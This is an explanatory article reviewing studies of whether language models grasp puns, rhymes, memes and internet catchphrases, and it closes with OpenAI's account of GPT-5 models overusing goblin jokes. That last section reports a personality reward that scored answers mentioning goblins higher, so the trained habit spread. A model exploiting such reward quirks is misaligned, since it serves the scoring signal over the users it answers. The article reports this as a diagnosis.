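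The models did better at naming the words in real puns. Zangari and colleagues gave one point for naming the pun word and one for naming the alternative. On the new puns, GPT-4o averaged 1.5 out of 2, DeepSeek-R1 1.3 and Mistral 3 0.8. Only three of the seven models named the right words more than 70% of the time. But a model gets no points for a pun it fails to recognise, so the scores depend on both recognising puns and naming their words. For the puns they did recognise, most of the models could justify their answers well.

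Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers, the rest of the sentence didn't support the meanings the model gave. In 50, it paired words that were not similar enough to make a pun. It rarely got the meaning of a word wrong, so it mainly failed at checking whether the joke worked.

### Is it an illusion of understanding?

Some summaries of the study were sweeping. Morris (2025) covered it in The Guardian in *Can't tech a joke*, with a headline stating that AI does not understand puns. In Cardiff University's announcement, *Why the long interface?* (2025), co-author Jose Camacho-Collados called the models' understanding of puns "just an illusion". According to the announcement, their success rate with unfamiliar puns can be as low as 20%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

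The 20% score is far below chance, which is evidence of a bias toward answering "pun" as well as of ignorance. Each altered category in PunBreak contains only non-puns, so a program would score 0% there by always answering "pun" and 100% by always answering "no", whether or not it understood anything. The models could recognize unfamiliar puns, with recall usually above 90% on the 128 newly collected ones, but they were bad at rejecting non-puns that looked like puns.

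Zangari and colleagues suggest that the models may be "fixing" the pun by responding to the original joke behind the altered one. People do this too. A copy editor who read that fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern might well suspect that somebody had ruined a joke about dragons, and it isn't obvious that she should answer "no" if asked only whether the sentence contains a pun. It would help to know how often ordinary readers accept these sentences as puns. Zangari and colleagues admit that some of their altered sentences may be accidental puns, and their annotators agreed only moderately in a pilot.

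This defence might excuse "wyvern", which is close to "dragon" in meaning, but it can't excuse the explanation of "ukulele". Someone repairing that sentence would say that the word should have been "attention", and would not claim to hear a pun in "ukulele" itself. A model with functional understanding could also say that the dragon sentence resembles a pun but doesn't work.

Asking the models to support their answers with the pun word and its alternative also raised their precision on PunnyPattern by 9.8%. This is hard to explain if the models knew only what puns usually look like.

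### Newer models and the cost of a quick answer

A test with pictures found the same effect on a larger scale. For *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a set of 445 illustrated puns and 890 non-puns. In one pun, two pears hold hands above the caption "We make a great pear". A matching non-pun replaces the pears with apples but keeps the rest of the picture and caption, so nothing sounds like "pair". The eleven models tested included GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in late 2025.

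These models made the old mistake when they only had to say whether something was a pun. They did better when they also had to give a reason and name the two words and their senses. For puns based on sound, the share of non-puns they rejected was:

| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.8% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.4% | 35.3% |

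When GPT-5.1 explained its answers, its accuracy on non-puns rose by 53 percentage points, but it recognised only 79.4% of the real puns, down from 93.3% with quick answers. The gain was much larger than the loss, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to say "pun". It apparently had knowledge about puns that its quick answers didn't use. Changing the question to ask whether the example was *not* a pun also raised GPT-5.1's quick rejections from 38% to 58%.

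These results suggest that "illusion" is too strong a word for GPT-5.1's grasp of puns, but they don't show that its understanding is reliable. A person who understands puns hardly needs to write out a table of words and senses to see that two apples don't make a pair. The newer models also differ a great deal, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly two thirds of the non-puns even when it had to explain them.

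Sound is a particular weakness. A language model receives text in tokens, which often hide how a word is pronounced, and it has never heard anyone speak unless its training included audio. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, measured the problem by giving models a pun and its pun word and asking for the alternative. They compared the sounds of the two words with the formula

similarity = 1 − (number of sounds to change) / (number of sounds in the longer word)

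"Dragon" and "drag on" have six sounds each in phonetic spelling and differ in one vowel, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. "Wyvern", in a British accent, shares only its final sound with "drag on" and gets about 0.17. When a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave a wrong alternative, the word often had a low similarity to the pun word, so it could not have made a pun however well it fitted the meaning.

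Su and colleagues then used a pronunciation dictionary to give the models a list of similar-sounding words to choose from. On the standard set, the small model's score rose from 37.5% to 59.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 73.8% to 83.4%. These gains probably overstate how much the list helps, because the method as they describe it offers the list only after a wrong answer, when a second attempt can hardly lower the score. Still, some of the failures plausibly come from missing information about sounds, much as someone who has only read a foreign language may miss its puns.

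Neither paper tested the leading models of 2026. Su and colleagues used one of that year's models, GPT-5.5, only to help sort 5,730 puns into types. GPT-4o scored highest at finding the alternative word in those puns without the dictionary, with 87.6%. Qwen 3.5, a smaller model released in 2026, scored 67.7%.

### Defining a concept and applying it

The gap between explaining and judging also appears outside jokes. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. The title refers to the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In the opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it picks one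 that doesn't rhyme, yet it correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme when asked about it.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from why exams work for people. An examiner can't ask every possible question about a concept, so she asks a few that anyone who misunderstood it would probably get wrong. They call the smallest set of such questions a keystone set. Formally, let *f*\* be the correct way of judging what counts as an instance of a concept, and let *F* be the set of all the ways people judge it, including mistaken ones. A set of questions *S* is a keystone set if *f*\* is the only member of *F* that answers every question in *S* correctly. A person who passes *S* must therefore understand the concept. A model may judge the concept in a way that isn't in *F*, and it can then pass *S* and still get other questions wrong. They call such a wrong answer a potemkin.

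The experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The "potemkin rate" measures how often a model failed at these tasks after defining the concept correctly, scaled so that 1 means chance performance. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for writing and editing. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing is wrong half the time, a rate of 0.55 means the model was wrong about 27% of the time.

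This is good evidence that a correct definition tells you less about a model than an examiner would hope. It is weaker evidence that the model has no understanding of the concept, because 73% is well above chance on such questions and a system with only a memorised definition would have no obvious way to reach it. Mancoridis and colleagues can reply that a person who understood the concept would do better. But plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own) and fail to find one in a simple game. If people like that are common, a definition isn't a keystone set even for people, and the contrast with models is smaller than the argument requires.

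Another objection is that the word "potemkin" suggests a façade with nothing behind it, while the errors might come from several partly independent skills. The rhyme example fits the idea of separate skills well, because GPT-4o could define the scheme and judge the rhyme but failed to use either ability when choosing a word. People who know the rules of grammar make similar slips in speech, though not usually when they have plenty of time to fill in one blank.

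### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Tests of behaviour can't show what a model was doing when it chose a word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated this for rhymes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

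Anthropic points out in its account of the work that the last word must both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense of the carrot. The team initially guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and looked for a rhyme only near the end of the line. But a writer who works that way can easily reach a point where no rhyming word fits. The alternative is to choose "rabbit" first and build a line that leads to it.

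The researchers distinguished between these possibilities as follows:

1. They built a more readable stand-in for the model. A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers trained a replacement for parts of the network whose units, called features, are far more numerous but mostly inactive at any given moment. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or idea.
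2. They looked at which features were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Among them were features for "rabbit" and "habit", both of which rhyme with "grab it".
3. They traced how these features affected later words. The "rabbit" feature influenced the words leading up to "rabbit" as well as "rabbit" itself.
4. They changed the features inside the original model and let it write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "habit". When they instead inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

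The last step matters most because it shows that the feature helped cause the ending: when the researchers changed the feature, the ending changed too. Without that test, the feature's early activity might have been only a by-product. Suppressing "rabbit" is especially informative, since it removes something the model had produced by itself. Inserting "green" shows that the model can write towards a word it has been given, which is less surprising.

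This gives some support to Piantadosi and Hill's 2022 view that models probably do some implicit planning. It also counts against the common argument that models cannot prepare for a later word because they are trained to produce one word at a time. Training penalizes errors in predicting each next word, but a model that already represents "rabbit" will better predict the words before it, so training can reward planning without directly targeting it.

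The experiment shows less about understanding, since choosing the rhyme early could itself be a pattern learned from many poems. The "green" line also somewhat weakens the case for calling the model a poet. A person writing a rhyming couplet who found herself heading for "green" would probably notice that something was wrong, whereas the model finished the line fluently without the rhyme.

The plan also doesn't imply that the model knew it was planning. The researchers found the features by looking inside the model, not by asking it, and a model may not have access to a plan that shaped its sentence when it describes what it did.

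The team behind a follow-up project also complained, on the funding site Manifund, that Anthropic had given a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. The team's paper, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), calls the Anthropic study qualitative and proposes much simpler methods that work on many models. The two teams overlapped, since Callum McDougall worked on both papers.

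*What's the plan?* mainly uses steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. The paper reports that steering can change a model's rhyme, for example to one ending in "-ight", or its answer to a question, such as "whale". The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude 3.5 Haiku or to one couplet about a carrot.

The two studies may not have found the same thing, however. A feature for "rabbit" represents a particular word, with a meaning that suits carrots and hunger. Steering towards "-ight" might only make words with that ending more likely, leaving the choice between "night" and "light" until later. Both would prepare the model for a rhyme, but only representing a particular word is much like having a point in mind and writing towards it. Steering also shows only how a model behaves when someone intervenes, so it needs to be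 combined with evidence that the model represents the rhyme without intervention.

### From rhymes to puns

Rhyme and wordplay both depend on sound, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan for "rabbit" while GPT-4o treated "ukulele" as sounding like "you-kill-LLM". These are different models, but the tasks also differ. Poems and song lyrics put rhyming words in predictable places, so a model can learn which words go together without hearing them. Far less text would show that two expressions do *not* sound alike. A pun also requires more than a rhyme, because its word has to fit in two ways and the reader has to keep both in mind.

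Researchers could test this with the method from the rhyme experiment. When a model reads "I bought a boat because it was for sail", they could look for features for "sale" as well as for sailing, then suppress the "sale" features and see whether the model still recognises the joke. If it gave the same explanation, it would probably be relying on how the sentence looks or on having seen the pun before.

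Altered puns would be even more useful, because they could show whether models really are "fixing" the joke. If they are, a feature for the original word, "dragon", should become active when a model reads "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern", and suppressing that feature should make the model more likely to reject the sentence. This would mean that the model had understood the original joke but missed the change. If no such feature appears and the model still calls the sentence a pun, it more likely accepts anything with the form of a pun, which would be much closer to parroting.

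## Explaining memes: tests on pictures and catchphrases

Most memes require more background knowledge than puns do, because the reader has to recognise a face, a film scene or a phrase as well as follow the wording. Before researchers tested models on memes, they used *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of contests into three tasks: picking a cartoon's caption from five options, picking the better of two captions for it, and explaining the joke. People matched captions to cartoons correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for the best model that worked from the pictures and 84.5% for GPT-4, which received written descriptions instead. Crowdworkers preferred human explanations to GPT-4's more than two thirds of the time.

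Models have since caught up on part of this. GPT-4 Turbo could pick the better of two captions about 70% of the time, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) asked models to find one top-ten caption among others ranked around 1,000th. The model in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) did only slightly worse at choosing captions than Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained a model on step-by-step analyses of cartoons. It picked the crowd's favourite in 76.1% of pairs, and they report that this was better than non-experts did.

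These results are only loosely related to cultural references. Some captions depend on one, such as a joke that alludes to the primatologist Jane Goodall, but others need only everyday knowledge. In two of the three original tasks, the model chooses between captions written by someone else, so it can succeed without being able to explain the joke.

### Marking an explanation in four parts

In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) had models explain memes in their own words and marked four parts of each explanation separately, because a single mark doesn't show what went wrong. They collected 1,253 memes between June and December 2025, 768 in Chinese from the video site Bilibili and 485 in English from Reddit and the meme-making site ImgFlip. Half of the memes are about anime, comics and video games.

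In one of the Chinese memes, a man with a long black beard and an old-fashioned official's hat holds up an Oscar statuette. Someone has pasted his head onto a body in a modern black suit. The caption reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral". The two men are rival strategists in the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang weeps bitterly at the funeral, and people now joke that he was acting, which is why the meme shows him with an Oscar.

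The four parts of a complete explanation are:

- **Visual**: the bearded man, the hat, the suit, the statuette and the words of the caption.
- **Identity**: the man is Zhuge Liang, from that novel, and the statuette is an Oscar. Only exact names count, so "an ancient official" would fail.
- **Knowledge**: he wept at his rival's funeral, and people suspect that he was faking.
- **Reasoning**: the meme treats a political performance as a film performance that deserves a prize.

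One model described the official and the statuette correctly but interpreted the meme as being about political scheming. It passed the visual part and failed the other three. Failing to recognise a face cannot fully explain this, because the caption names both men and the model still didn't connect them with the funeral scene.

Each meme has a checklist with about 12 yes-or-no items on average, spread over the four parts. A part scores 1 if the explanation satisfies all of its items and 0 otherwise. The main score multiplies the four:

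success = visual × identity × knowledge × reasoning

An explanation is therefore complete only if nothing on the checklist is missing. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked every explanation, and an item counted only when both passed it. The top five of the 26 models scored as follows, in percent, with the human result for comparison:

| | Complete | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning |
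|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 86.0 | 68.7 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Two people (150 memes) | 83.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

All 26 models did better on the picture than on the background knowledge, by 14.6 to 29 percentage points. Models with almost the same total can also differ on the separate marks. Claude Opus 5 and the open model Kimi K2.5 were 0.4 points apart overall, but Claude described the pictures better and Kimi was much better at naming who was in them.

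For the human scores, reported in an appendix, two people answered the same prompt as the models for 150 of the memes, without seeing the checklists. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within five points of them on the visual part but was about 20 points behind on identity and knowledge. The comparison is a little rough, since Gemini's scores are for all 1,253 memes. The two people were also bilingual and familiar with online meme culture. Someone who had never visited Bilibili would presumably do far worse on its memes, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't understand jokes.

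Familiarity seems to matter for the models too. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained 76.7% of the English memes completely but only 49.9% of the Chinese ones. This is partly because more of the Chinese memes are about anime, comics and games, which are harder for the models in either language. But on those subjects alone, Gemini still scored higher in English (64.9%) than in Chinese (47.1%).

### Is missing knowledge the main problem?

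In a median of only 2.2% of responses, the model named everyone and supplied the background but still got the joke wrong. This suggests that models can reason well about memes and fail mostly because they lack the facts.

But 2.2% is a share of all responses, including the many in which the model got the background wrong. A breakdown published by Wang and colleagues allows a fairer calculation, using only responses that had identity and knowledge right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had both right in about 64% of its responses, and about 3% of those failed on reasoning. InternVL3.5-38B, a much weaker open model, had both right in less than 5%, and about a third of those failed on reasoning. So the obvious conclusion fits the best models, but weaker models rarely have the facts and often miss the joke even when they do.

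Even for the best models, "knowledge" here means only what the explanation mentions, and the model may know more. Zhuge Liang is one of the most famous characters in Chinese literature, so a model that missed the funeral joke might well describe the funeral correctly if asked directly. He does many things in the novel, and a large part of getting the joke is picking out the one that explains the Oscar. An explanation that omits the funeral fails on knowledge, but the underlying mistake may be in reasoning.

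A follow-up question about each meme's background would show whether a model lacked the relevant fact or knew it but didn't see that it was relevant. For example, researchers could ask the models that failed the Zhuge Liang meme what he did at the funeral.

Wang and colleagues also tried to help the models, first by changing the instructions to encourage reasoning aloud. Across four models, this changed the share of complete explanations by at most 3.1 points, and not in a consistent direction. However, the ordinary prompt already included an instruction to analyse the image step by step, and it listed nearly the same four parts that the judges would mark. The experiment therefore compared two versions of step-by-step prompting, so it can't show that reasoning doesn't help. Asking for reasons did make a large difference with illustrated puns, where the alternative was to ask for only a yes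 or no.

The researchers then let the models search the web. Each model listed the text in the image, described the main visual clues, guessed who was pictured and proposed searches, then wrote its explanation after receiving the results. A second version added a database of about 5,000 characters and other cultural items, compiled from Know Your Meme and a Chinese encyclopedia of anime and games. This version compared the model's clues and guesses with the database and used the closest matches to write better searches. The table shows the percentage of complete explanations.

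| Model | Image only | Reasoning aloud | Web search | Search with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 47.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.5 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 19.7 |

The gains are consistent but modest. Even with the database, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed nearly 20 points below the two people. These small gains don't rule out that the models lacked only facts, because searching doesn't reliably supply them. A model that has no idea who is in the picture may search for the wrong thing.

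Many individual explanations also changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which the totals don't show. With the database search, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 26.5% of the explanations it had got wrong, but it made errors in 11.5% of those it had got right. With the reworded prompt, which supplied no facts, the figures were 16.3% and 10.5%. The models gave only one answer per meme in each condition, and most were on settings that make answers vary between attempts. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore probably ordinary variation, with the search contributing roughly the extra ten percentage points.

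Searching also made descriptions of the picture less complete in every comparison, by up to nine points for Qwen3-VL. Wang and colleagues examined explanations that had got worse and suspect that the search results crowded out details of the image.

### Can the marking be trusted?

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but it had also turned the human-written explanations into checklists and marked the answers. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself as a judge. It passed 62.8% of its own explanations, while GPT-5.1, judging alone, passed 72.7% of them. GPT-5.1 also ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55.1% and comes from GPT-5.1's own developer.

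The checklists are a more serious worry, because both judges used them. If Gemini split each human explanation into the points it would have made itself, its answers would have an advantage with either judge. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family, came second, which fits this suspicion, although Google's models may simply be better at memes. The human result limits how large the advantage can be, because the two people satisfied every item 83% of the time without having seen the checklists, and they presumably don't write like Gemini. Checklists written by people or by another company's model would settle whether Gemini had this advantage.

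Human raters also applied the checklists to 150 of the models' answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when two raters always agree. The paired judges' agreement with the raters' final decision was 0.81. This is strong evidence that the judges applied the checklists properly, but not that the checklists contain the right criteria.

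Some of the background facts in the annotations are odd choices because they can be read off the image. One English meme has the Avengers, a team of film superheroes, announce that the villain Thanos has wiped out half of all life. Below this, a puppet monkey labelled "Plants:" glances sideways and then looks away. The joke is that half the plants should have died too, and they are keeping quiet about it. The annotation lists as a background fact that people use this puppet to express discomfort or guilt, which anyone can see from its face. Another meme contrasts the Moon landing with a modern computer that struggles to run the Chrome browser. Its giant figure is labelled "4 KB of RAM in 1969", and the annotation gives this label as the figure's identity, which any model that can read would get right.

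About 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses passed on reasoning but failed on knowledge, perhaps because the knowledge items are strict. These responses explained the joke without mentioning all the required background, as people often do. Requiring all four parts therefore makes the models look somewhat worse at understanding than they are. When Wang and colleagues accepted any three of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 73.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol to 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 to 50.4%. The ranking hardly changed, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

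### Giving the model a note

Giving models the background directly avoids the problem of bad searches. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi with a short note about its cultural context. Thirteen models explained each meme in one sentence, with and without the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the thirteen, rated the explanations from nine of the others on a five-point scale. The average rating rose from 2.57 without the note to 3.43 with it.

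Other judges found the improvement too. Three human raters scored the same nine models on 100 memes per language, and the average score rose from about 2.75 to 3.54 with the notes. A second judge, from a different company, also rated every model higher with them. The gain was often largest in Bengali, the models' weakest language, where GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from 1.98 to 3.64. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by only 0.37 on average across the three languages, presumably because it started with more knowledge.

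It is less clear that the notes helped by supplying background, because some of them almost give away the joke. For a meme about two Bangladeshi cricketers, the note says that the meme is about both making similar mistakes on the field. The human explanations say that both break the stumps before catching the ball, and that the meme makes fun of this. A model could get a respectable mark by rephrasing the note. A better note would identify the players and explain the rule, but leave the model to work out that both made the same mistake.

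By the researchers' count, only about a third of the memes require cultural background to understand. In one Bengali meme, the caption is about how the speaker fits in at the office, and the picture shows a segment of orange squeezed in among cloves of garlic. Without a note, a model explained that the garlic stood for a tough, demanding office, and missed the comparison between the orange and the employee. With a note, it explained that the employee was hiding his real self to fit in. The note showed the model what kind of point to look for, rather than supplying a missing fact about Bangladesh or India.

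The automatic scores show the same weakness. One measures how closely an explanation matches the human ones in meaning. With the notes, the very small model Qwen3-VL-2B scored 67.7 on the English memes and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.2. Human raters scored Gemini much higher, at 4.10 compared with 3.24 for the small model. The small model probably did well on the automatic score partly because it stayed close to the wording of the note, which resembles the human explanations.

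The study also contains evidence that models lack more than knowledge. Two annotators sorted the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 12B by cause, and the researchers checked which ones the notes fixed. Depending on the language, the notes fixed between 13% and 33% of the Gemini errors that the annotators blamed on missing cultural knowledge, and between 9% and 22% of Gemma's. Notes about culture should have been best at fixing these errors, so either they often left out the relevant fact or the models had it and couldn't use it. Errors over wordplay, spelling and mixed languages were also hard to fix. Dipto and colleagues warn that the numbers in each category are small.

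### Chinese catchphrases: explaining them and choosing them

Catchphrases test knowledge and use of memes without requiring a model to interpret a picture. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, built a collection called CHIME from 1,458 Chinese internet phrases. One of them is "human outline master", a name for someone who shoots so badly in a video game that the bullets trace the outline of the target. Another, "your humble servant cannot do this", comes from a television drama in which an empress tearfully refuses an order from the emperor, and people now use it when they cannot resist dessert.

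The first task asked seven models, all released in 2024, to explain a phrase, give its origin if it had a known one, and write a sentence that used it. Human raters who had just read the correct answers judged the models' answers for 240 phrases. The second task asked a model to fill a gap in a sentence by choosing from five phrases, the right one and the four closest to it in meaning. In the table, the first three columns give the share of ratings that marked the model's answer fully accurate, and the last gives the share of gaps filled correctly.

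| | Meaning | Origin | Own sentence | Filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 35.4% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 68.5% | 35.9% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 14.4% | 51.7% | 71.8% |
| People (average of three) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 88.6% |

The models were far worse at identifying origins than at anything else. They attributed phrases to the wrong source or vaguely to social media. The low scores are less serious than they look, since many people apparently use the Boromir meme well without knowing where it came from.

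A model's ability to explain a phrase is a good but imperfect guide to whether it can use it. When models explained a phrase correctly, they chose it correctly in about 83% of the gaps, compared with an average of about 68% across all gaps for the seven models. When they filled a gap correctly, they could explain the phrase about 73% of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that recognising a fitting use is easier than explaining one. The task format may account for some of this difference, because a model that guesses will fill one gap in five correctly but can hardly guess an explanation. Explaining and using a catchphrase seem more closely linked than defining a rhyme scheme and completing a poem in it, perhaps because a catchphrase means little more than how people use it.

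The researchers then repeated the second task with the meanings of all five phrases printed next to them. GPT-4o's score rose from 73.4% to 89.6% and DeepSeek-V3's from 80.9% to 89.7%, slightly above the average for people, who were not given the meanings. The definitions removed about three fifths of GPT-4o's errors. This result is the clearest support in these tests for the view that models mainly lack knowledge and can apply it once they have it.

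The task is also much easier than explaining a picture. In one sample sentence, the speaker and a friend became "human outline masters" in a shooting game and did not hit a single person. The definition mentions bad aim in shooting games, so the right answer is obvious. A model could fill that gap by comparing the definition with the sentence, without knowing why the phrase is funny. A person would use a slang dictionary the same way.

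Phrases that depend on sound were the hardest for most of the models. Players use "shrimp meat, pig heart" for an opponent who wins and then says something hurtful. The phrase is nonsense in Chinese too, but it sounds almost like a saying about killing a man and then condemning his heart. DeepSeek-V3 correctly filled 71.3% of the gaps for such phrases and GPT-4o 54.9%, compared with 88.3% for people. When explaining the phrases, the models sometimes missed the wordplay and gave the literal meaning. English puns caused the same difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 came closer to people on quotations, scoring 79.1% against a human average of 82.5%.

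### New memes and memes that don't work

The phrases in CHIME came from a public website that explains memes, so the models' training data may have included the explanations. The site's entries date from August 2020 to September 2024, and the tested version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from June 2024. Its training data cannot include the last entries but may include most of the others. Comparing its scores on early and late entries would give only a rough idea of how much recall contributed, because a phrase can circulate for months before anyone writes an entry about it.

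MemeBench is more recent, but its collection dates don't show when anyone first posted the memes. Most of the references in its published examples are old. The film with Thanos came out in 2018, and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* is centuries old. But the combinations, such as Zhuge Liang with an Oscar, may be new. Explaining an unfamiliar combination of familiar things takes more than recall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this, if the combinations really were unfamiliar to it. Knowing a few popular characters would not help a model much, because Wang and colleagues counted 2,072 characters, works and other named things, and 86.9% of them appear in only one meme of the collection.

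A cleaner test would use templates that started to circulate after a model's training ended, with a few examples and any news the model needed to understand them. It would also include bad copies, such as "One does not simply / breathe" or the Zhuge Liang picture with the caption changed to a wedding. MemeBench's annotators kept only memes with a meaning that somebody could explain, and CHIME includes only phrases that at least one of five people recognised. A model can therefore assume that every item has a point and look for one. It is never penalised for explaining a joke that isn't there, which is the mistake models made with broken puns. A model could score highly on the existing tests and still explain both bad copies with complete confidence.

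### Why a funny meme doesn't settle the matter

Writing a good meme seems like a harder test than explaining one, because the writer has to come up with the joke. In their survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rank producing humour above recognising and explaining it, and argue that doing it well requires at least a partial understanding of what makes something funny. This is plausible for a writer who succeeds regularly and on request, but much less so for any single funny result.

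A program can learn what successful jokes look like without any information about their subject. Hessel and colleagues trained a model to pick the better of two captions without any information about the cartoon. It chose the same caption as the *New Yorker* editors 64.5% of the time, while three people who could see the cartoon did so 64.6% of the time. Seeing the cartoon does help in predicting the public's favourites, where the model scored 59.4% and the people scored 83.7%. But something in the wording alone makes a caption more likely to please an editor. A program that writes captions could use the same patterns and sometimes produce one that happens to fit the cartoon.

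Selection matters just as much. The contest attracts about 6,000 different captions for a typical cartoon, and the magazine prints three. If a model writes a hundred captions and a person posts the best one, the audience is responding to the person's judgement as well as the model's output. Templates also help, because a viewer who sees the picture of Boromir and the words "One does not simply" already expects an impossible task. A program that filled in the bottom line with random everyday activities would therefore occasionally be funny.

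Audience ratings of single memes therefore measure the memes more than the model that made them. Testing whether a model can recognize its own failures would be more informative. Suppose two models each fill in the bottom line of the Boromir meme a hundred times, and both produce the same three funny captions. The first model can pick out those three and explain what is wrong with the rest, while the second rates all hundred equally highly. Their best memes would get the same ratings, but only the first model would have shown that it can tell when the joke works.

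## Why GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to overuse jokes comparing software faults, kitchen appliances and awkward situations to goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, often when users had asked about nothing of the sort. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". Most of the jokes make sense without explanation, but it was unclear why ChatGPT made so many of them.

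OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. A word that was rare before could still be rare after a 175% rise, and OpenAI wasn't alarmed. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger increase. Some users complained that "goblin" now came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

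### The Nerdy personality and its reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, a setting that adds a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation starts). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts that OpenAI published do not mention goblins. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the difference in rate:

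(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

So a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

Some of that gap would exist without any fault in training, because a prompt that asks for playful language will get more of it. But the gap also grew from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881%, to about 40 times the earlier level. If the prompt stayed the same between the two models, the increase must have come from what the newer model had learned.

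OpenAI identified a likely cause: a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score answers with either word higher.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", since an answer that contains it is probably more playful throughout. A stricter check would replace "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answer and score it again. But the habit would grow in much the same way whether the word or the playful tone raised the score, because training makes everything in a highly scored answer more likely.

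A reward can only favour things that a model already writes now and then, so the first goblins must have come from somewhere else, probably human writing. Engineers have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults, and a commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted an old Unix manual in which a gnome collects the characters that the user types. OpenAI rejects the idea that the models were just following an internet trend, because a trend should have affected the personalities more evenly. That is a good argument about the increase, but it doesn't explain why the models mentioned goblins rather than, say, wizards.

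### How the habit spread

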